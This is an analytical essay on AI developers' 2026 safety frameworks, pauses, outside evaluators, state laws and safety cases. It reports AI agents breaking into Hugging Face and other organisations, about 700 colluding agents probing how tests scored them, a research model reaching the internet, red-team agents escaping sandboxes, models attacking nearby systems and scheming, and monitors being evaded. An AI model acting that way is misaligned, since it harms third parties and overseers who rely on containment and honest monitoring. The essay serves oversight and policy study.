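At the Critical level, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed when OpenAI published the policy in April 2025. OpenAI gave examples of safeguards for the High level and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical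 abilities.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls and continued the rest. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

On 18 August, OpenAI still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of jobs on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same post, OpenAI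 said its safeguards were good enough for release.

The rollout of GPT-6 Astra began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. But OpenAI restricted its most dangerous abilities, at first letting only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

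### Did OpenAI keep the promise?

OpenAI can argue that it kept this commitment. The clause required it to specify safeguards, not to finish building them, and it had described its new controls before it formally classed Astra as Critical. A total halt might also have been counterproductive, because training a model to refuse harmful requests is itself development. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first.

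But OpenAI never announced a complete halt to Astra's development, and it did not update the framework when it had said it expected to. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress. On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

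It also isn't clear what the safeguards had to achieve. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI is supposed to choose a way to measure each safeguard and a level of effectiveness it must reach. The 1 September announcement gives some results without the levels. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt were independent, someone who made five would get past Astra's refusals at least once with a probability of:

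1 − 0.915⁵ ≈ 36%

OpenAI has other protections that might stop such a person, including automated classifiers and tighter limits on suspicious accounts. The announcement doesn't state the Critical standard, so it's impossible to tell from it whether all the protections together meet that standard.

On a narrow reading, then, OpenAI kept its promise. Outsiders will find it hard to prove more than that, because OpenAI decided both when Astra counted as Critical and what counted as adequate protection. It announced both decisions on the same day, so it never described Astra as Critical while also saying that the safeguards were not ready. If OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical on 7 August, continuing any of the work would have been much harder to justify.

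### Hugging Face and the first pauses

OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible. Astra was not involved.

If such an incident gave OpenAI reasonable evidence that its safeguards were not working, its framework required it to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards were sufficient. The framework did not require a pause, but OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work in which they could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then let jobs resume as it judged them safe. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

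In its August post, OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to both the breach and Astra's growing abilities, but in its September account it attributed the pause to the breach. If the later account is right, an accident led to a clearer stop than the Critical threshold did.

The breach also showed that OpenAI had applied its safeguards unevenly. It had mainly monitored internal coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It later tested the safeguards used on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. If so, OpenAI already had adequate protection but wasn't using it where it tested its most capable models.

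OpenAI then wrote a much more specific rule, which requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Critics ask for this kind of advance commitment, but OpenAI made it only after its agents had harmed another company.

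By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November California sued the company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The two totals may count different things.

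### Breaches at other companies

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. If each breach came from a single run, the rate was one in 47,000 runs, and a company that checked only a few thousand could easily miss it. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software.

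Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy probably did not require it to stop anything, because neither of the situations in which it must delay seems to have applied. Dario Amodei has since written that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a significant lead unlikely, and the incidents at OpenAI make it hard to believe that every rival could have made a strong safety argument. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had nevertheless halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it did more than its policy required, but only after its models had broken into real organisations.

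Other developers had similar incidents. Meta said in August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test by the security start-up Irregular. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU. Anthropic deserves some credit by comparison for searching its own records and publishing what it found.

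### OpenAI's second pause

When OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, it said new safety and security requirements were in place. About three weeks later, one of its research models gained limited internet access when it should have had none. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and paused training of its most capable models.

The pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found some and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and tightened its network restrictions. It also reported that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

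These tests are good evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously. They also show that its August requirements left serious gaps, even if the September incident was unrelated to the large run OpenAI had restarted. By 18 November, OpenAI had adopted the simpler rule of training frontier models with no live internet access.

OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough, and announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

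### The shelved release

After its own researchers raised safety concerns, OpenAI halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, before the public could use it. Of the 2026 cases, this comes closest to a safety framework working as intended, since OpenAI had promised not to release a highly capable model until safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

The decision also shows that a good result on one model guarantees little about the next. In tests modelled partly on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards switched off, tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task 56% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did so in these tests, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date. Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, the company held back that model's successor because of concerns about unauthorised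 behaviour.

OpenAI said it had to balance the new model's capability against that behaviour. This describes a judgement with no fixed pass mark, so different managers might have released the same model. In November OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run from November to January is a better test of whether a company will stop before something goes wrong. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

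Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. It had already moved dozens from teams that train and run its models. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considered typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry.

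Six weeks is still a short time. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Suppose the company made no progress at all for six weeks and then returned to that speed. Over a year it would still make as much progress as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed:

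(52 − 6) × 2 = 92

The real effect on capability is probably smaller, because Anthropic is continuing other research during the delay. But six weeks of work by more than 100 additional people could help considerably with security and alignment.

### What the pauses have in common

The table compares the main pauses and delays.

| Work that stopped | What prompted it | Length | What the company wanted before continuing |
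|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face breach, and possibly Astra's abilities | Two weeks | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Repairs, after agents had tested the defences |
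| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Concerns from OpenAI's researchers | No end date given in September | A model that met its safety standards |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | A decision to raise its standards | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

On a favourable reading, both companies stopped valuable work without a regulator ordering them to. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". InfoCom reports that OpenAI also said the pause had harmed its competitive position, and that it had acted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This is evidence against the strong claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop alone.

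However, most of these stops also served the companies' own interests. A developer whose agents break into other businesses may face lawsuits, lose customers and see its own systems threatened, so it would have good reason to stop and make repairs even if it cared nothing about superintelligence. Anthropic's delay does not seem to have worried investors, since its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, though one day's price is weak evidence. None of these cases shows what a company would do if staying safe meant stopping for a year while a rival moved ahead. Amodei wrote in the same essay that pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

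The less favourable reading is that the companies improvised. OpenAI's framework called for a halt at the Critical level, but the company paused only part of the work. After the Hugging Face breach, the framework called for a review, and the company paused training. Anthropic delayed its next model although its policy probably didn't require it to. Someone who had read both policies in June could not have predicted which work would stop, for how long, or what would allow it to resume.

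In each of these cases, the company that wanted to continue also decided when it was safe to do so. Improvising can produce good decisions, and in several cases the companies were more cautious than their policies required. But a company free to exceed its policy can also fall short of it, and outsiders cannot know in advance which it will do.

Outside evaluators could make those decisions less dependent on the company's own judgement. In September, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November give evaluators only "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge.

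## Who can check a company's plan

An outsider who wanted to check OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra would have needed to read the company's plan, see the evidence that Astra met it, and test the model themselves in case OpenAI had missed something. They would also have needed the power to delay the release if the tests went badly. The public had the plan and a few of OpenAI's own results.

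The table shows how far the main laws and voluntary arrangements provide for checking a company's plan. Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company with access to some of its systems. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement between the US government and leading AI companies.

| Arrangement | Reading the plan | Seeing the evidence | Testing the systems | Power to act |
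|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Public, apart from redactions | Public summaries | Company describes any outside testing | Fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Public, apart from redactions | Public summaries | Company describes any outside testing | Fines; a regulator can also write rules |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Public | Public summaries; an auditor sees more | Company describes any outside testing | Fines |
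| EU AI Act and code of practice | Goes to the EU's AI Office | Commission can demand it | Commission can evaluate models | Fines, restrictions and recalls |
| White House Accord | Up to the company | Up to the company | Up to the company | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Broad, with some exclusions | Much as Anthropic's own risk teams can | None, but METR can publish |
| OpenAI's four pilots | In part | Selected records | Selected models | None, but evaluators can publish within limits |

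### A plan, or a good plan

California requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models, according to the digest of SB 53 on CalMatters. The company describes its own approach to catastrophic risk and must follow it, so a company that published weak thresholds and kept to them would comply. It may also redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if it describes what kind of information it left out and why.

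Lawmakers chose this approach deliberately. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly calls the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed. The law's text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), says that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation. Those companies would include a developer like Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue.

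New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it into line with California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York will therefore also require developers to have a plan and follow it, without requiring that the plan be good, though its Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act and could use them to require more.

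The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer can now be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. The act's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so even the smallest of them would pay no more than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a first violation, and might lose more from the bad publicity.

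Illinois adds a way to check whether a company follows its own plan. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires developers to publish a framework, comply with it and update it every year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover the risks of using models internally. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor each year. Latham & Watkins describes this as a compliance audit, so an auditor could find that a company had followed its plan even if the plan was poor.

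An auditor with access to OpenAI's records might have been able to answer questions that outsiders could not in 2026, such as when the company first had good evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level and whether it should have halted more of the work. But OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after its first public warning, so an annual audit would probably have come too late to affect the decision to release it.

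The European Union comes closest to requiring a good plan. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories set criteria for acceptable risk and agree not to proceed with a model that doesn't meet them.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can challenge a plan for being inadequate, while the American states can mainly punish a company for ignoring its own plan. But each company still proposes its own criteria,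 and the Act mainly covers models on the European market, so a model that a company uses only in its American offices could fall largely outside it.

### Duplicated rules and federal opposition

Developers' complaint that they have to satisfy several governments at once is a weak objection to the frameworks themselves. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws. But the three states' definitions and requirements are nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, which adds that OpenAI has endorsed them as the foundation for a national standard. OpenAI also uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to address both Californian and European law.

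The objection would be stronger if every state demanded its own audit, because auditors are in short supply and might spend their time repeating one another's work. States could avoid this by accepting audits done for other states.

The federal government also opposes the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot overturn a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, but a successful challenge could block the Illinois audits before they begin.

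Trump has preferred voluntary measures and praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing." The Accord he presented in September 2026 encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. A company could do this while giving the evaluator very little to examine.

### Six days at OpenAI

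How much outsiders can learn depends on time and methods as well as access, as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit first spent two days on site at OpenAI. They later made two more visits, for a total of six days.

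In its report of 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them, not to steal the answers.

Three people each reading two messages a minute for eight hours a day would finish about 17,000 in six days, a quarter of the total. The investigators therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

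Greenblatt also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what AI agents are trying to do when many of them work together. The report is therefore more reliable on what the agents did than on why they did it. More days on site would have let people read more of the messages, but would not have given them better ways to work out what the agents were trying to do.

### Evaluators inside the companies

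The breach also strengthened the case for giving outside evaluators earlier access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about whether a company monitors all internal use of its models.

Anthropic has given METR the deepest access announced so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

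Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August Risk Report. SecureBio has the lowest of three tiers of access, and evaluators in that tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's pilots are narrower than METR's work at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control.
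- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the two organisations have a preliminary agreement on another test of the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

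Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more information. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish its results on such models, which outsiders have had the least chance to test.

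Talking to staff is also difficult. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). thezvi records that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which would show them what employees discuss with one another. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

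Some employees may not want to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators could lose one of their best sources, even if the firings were justified.

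### What Anthropic's redactions hid

The best test of outside review so far is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. The team estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but they were very unsure and would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

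METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

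The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of AI progress can trigger the automated-research threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Readers of only the public version could not have known how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

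Readers still cannot check METR's reasoning. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would harm the company commercially and give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

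His argument is a good reason to withhold the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy. Some arrangements already make this distinction. For example, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though the committee is part of OpenAI's structure.

Security is another fair reason for delay. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A report that described an unfixed weakness in a company's security could help an attacker. But without a deadline, a company could hold back an embarrassing finding by delaying the fix.

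### Who pays, and who decides

METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for this work, although METR accepts free use of their models. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, Faculty, is an AI business that belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

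Refusing payment protects evaluators' independence but limits how much work they can do. Non-profits that live on donations have to keep up with some of the richest companies in the world, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "as always, is money." Companies also choose their evaluators, so one that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, even if it took no payment. Illinois still has this problem because developers there will hire their own auditors.

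Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. No evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI can stop a training run or a release. When METR doubted Anthropic's judgement about its own threshold, METR could say so publicly, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decided how to respond.

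## What a minimally credible plan would have to contain

A company can write a credible plan before anyone has solved alignment. It can meet some of the Future of Life Institute's demands without a solution, but others require one.

### Which of the Institute's demands are minimal

The hardest demand to meet is for a technical agenda that is "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" very soon. No company can honestly promise this yet. A minimally credible plan would list the methods the company is trying, the results that would show they work, and what the company won't build until it has those results.

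The Institute also wants companies to show that they would detect a misaligned system and reliably stop it from escaping. A company can do part of this now by measuring how often its monitors catch bad behaviour that testers have planted. It can't yet show that these monitors would help contain a system far more capable than the people who built the monitors.

A minimally credible plan would also need criteria for halting and a protocol for serious warning signs, such as a model trying to copy itself to another computer. Companies can decide on both in advance without any scientific discovery. A security roadmap is also a fair demand, although a company may need government help to carry out its final steps.

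Governance after AGI is partly a company's responsibility. To guard against insiders seizing power, a company can make sure that nobody, including the chief executive, can use its most capable model without leaving a record or remove its restrictions without someone else's approval. It can also say who would control the system on the day it first works. But the Institute also asks how companies will distribute the benefits if AI causes mass unemployment. That is mostly a question for governments, and a company could have a credible safety plan without answering it.

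### Nine things to include

Without the demands for a solved problem, nine items remain. Each prevents a particular failure.

1. Assumptions and their warning signs. The company lists what the plan depends on and which results would show that an assumption is failing. Otherwise staff may keep relying on a safeguard after it has stopped working.
2. A safety argument for each stage of capability. This prevents the company from treating good results on today's model as proof about a much stronger one.
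3. Evidence required before training, internal use and release. The company sets the pass marks before it sees the results, so that managers can't decide afterwards that whatever the model scored was good enough.
4. Rules for stopping and restarting. A company without them has to improvise in a crisis, and may resume as soon as it has repaired the latest fault.
5. A named decision-maker who can say no. This prevents a warning from passing through several committees, none of which has to act on it.
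6. Security matched to the threat, including the threat from insiders. A thief who copies the model, or an executive with unmonitored access, can get around every other safeguard.
7. Staff, computing power and dates. Safety teams can otherwise run short without anyone outside noticing, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly did.
8. Outside verification. Without it, the public has only the company's word that it met its own standards.
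9. A fallback if alignment remains unsolved or rivals don't stop. A company that has none may reach the most dangerous step with no option except to go ahead.

The fallback has to address unsolved alignment and competition from rivals separately. If alignment is unsolved, the company can stay below a stated level of capability and use its existing models for research and defence. It also has to say whether it would stay below that level if rivals carried on regardless. A company might honestly answer no, which would be useful because governments would then know they can't rely on its limit.

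### How a safety case works

The usual way to supply the second and third items is a safety case. The builder has to argue that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, rather than only meet fixed requirements. Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and other industries followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

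A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives an argument and evidence for each. In Feakins and colleagues' worked example, the top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. They divide this claim by hazard, including the model helping someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and deceptive alignment, in which the model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, they argue that the developer has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and they attach test results or other data to each control.

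In one branch, the claim might be that the model rarely schemes against its developers. The argument would be that developers have trained it to reason about written safety rules before it acts, which makes scheming less likely. The evidence would be OpenAI and Apollo Research's report that this kind of training cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%.

The test results may be misleading, because the model may have recognised the tests or the tests may not resemble the situations in which it would gain most from scheming. Even 1% may be too high. At a 1% chance per task, the model would scheme in 10,000 of a million tasks. The developer can add another safeguard, such as monitoring, and make a separate argument for it. Some risk will remain, which engineers call residual risk, and a named "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

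This branch is an alignment argument, because it depends on the model not being inclined to do harm. Stelling and colleagues list it alongside arguments from inability and from control. An inability argument is usually the easiest to support, but it stops working as models improve, so a company whose plan extends to superintelligence has to say when it will stop relying on that argument and what will replace it.

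Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have published templates for such cases, and Feakins and colleagues find faults in them. One template puts evidence directly under the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. If a model failed 50 hacking tests, for example, the case would still need a reason to think that a real attacker with more time and better tools would also fail.

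Their larger complaint is that most templates begin when the model is finished. Although they define a safety case as an argument about deployment, they want developers to start writing it when development begins and keep revising it until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights confirm only part of this. The equivalent decisions in AI include what dangerous material to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that performs better but reasons in a way people can't read.

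Safety cases can also become a formality, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt has criticised them for harming people's reasoning, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout a project. Both can be right, but people who have to produce a convincing document will tend to look for evidence that supports it, so somebody else needs the job of finding its flaws. OpenAI's guidelines for training call for dissents and "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that even the full guidelines would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

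### Turning a vague promise into a checkable one

Many existing promises depend on a word that the company can define later. OpenAI promises not to release models with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. It makes a similar promise about AI that improves itself with no human involvement: "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Nobody could show that OpenAI had broken this second promise, because the promise doesn't define "safely" or specify who decides.

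A checkable version might read:

- Trigger: OpenAI's agents complete 75% of their successful four- to eight-hour research tasks without anyone stepping in. The share OpenAI reported in September 2026 was below half.
- Evidence: an outside team hides 300 errors in safety research written by AI, and OpenAI's reviewers find at least 285 of them.
- Actor: evaluators whom OpenAI does not pay run the test. The head of safety can still refuse permission if the reviewers pass.
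- Deadline: 30 days after the trigger, and again before each new generation of models takes over the work.
- Consequence: if the reviewers fail, or the deadline passes with no result, the agents lose the ability to start training runs for new models within 24 hours. They regain it only after OpenAI publishes a pass.

The numbers are illustrative, and a critic might reasonably want the reviewers to find 299 errors. But with a stated number, people could debate whether it was the right one and tell whether OpenAI had kept its word. Most importantly, a missing result counts as a failure, so the company gains nothing by delaying the test.

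Staff could stay below the rule's trigger by making trivial interventions, so the evaluators would need to inspect a sample of the tasks. OpenAI could also rewrite the rule when it became inconvenient. State laws offer limited protection against this because they let a developer change its framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. A stronger plan would require the company to announce any loosening of the rule well before it takes effect.

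OpenAI already has one rule with most of these parts, which gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they have to pause the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, so a model could keep running for an hour if both steps take the full time. ITHome reports that OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, so the company could save most of that hour by pausing first and investigating afterwards. OpenAI's September guidelines move in this direction by proposing alerts that pause a run automatically, according to The Indian Express.

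Mowshowitz also suggests, on his blog thezvi, counting a model's attempt to break the rules as an incident even if safeguards prevented it or the model gave up. A company that counts only successful escapes may get its first warning too late.

Rules for restarting are less developed. In October 2026 three US government agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break out of their assigned limits. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should check that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before they restart the agents. They should also have a policy for shutting down when monitoring fails. An auditor could check these steps, but the final condition is that senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, and the guidance, as reported, does not say what level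 is acceptable.

### Adding up the risk

A company could follow good rules for every decision and still take too much risk overall. Suppose it makes 20 decisions to train, use or release a model, and each has a 0.5% chance of leading to catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A company could make 20 decisions in just over a year. Under the shortest waiting period Dario Amodei proposes, it could produce about six generations of models a year. If it had to decide on training, internal use and release for each, it would make 18 decisions a year. Three companies that each made 20 such decisions would together create a risk of about 26%.

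The risks may not be independent. If the same mistake lay behind all 20 decisions, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the total risk could be as low as 0.5%. It could not exceed 10%, however the risks were related. The lower figure is only mildly reassuring, because a company that based all its decisions on a mistaken assumption has probably also misjudged the 0.5% risk of each one.

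A plan therefore needs a tenth item, a limit on total risk across all decisions. To keep the total below 1% over 20 decisions, a company would have to keep the risk of each one to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. It would have no overall limit if it repeatedly gave itself a new full allowance after surviving ten decisions, on the grounds that their risk was behind it.

British safety regulation requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest this principle as a way round the problem that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe from AI seems to count as infinitely bad. But applying the principle means weighing the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents. If the harm really is infinite, no cost is disproportionate, so a company can't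 use the principle to decide when a system is safe enough and still needs a limit on risk.

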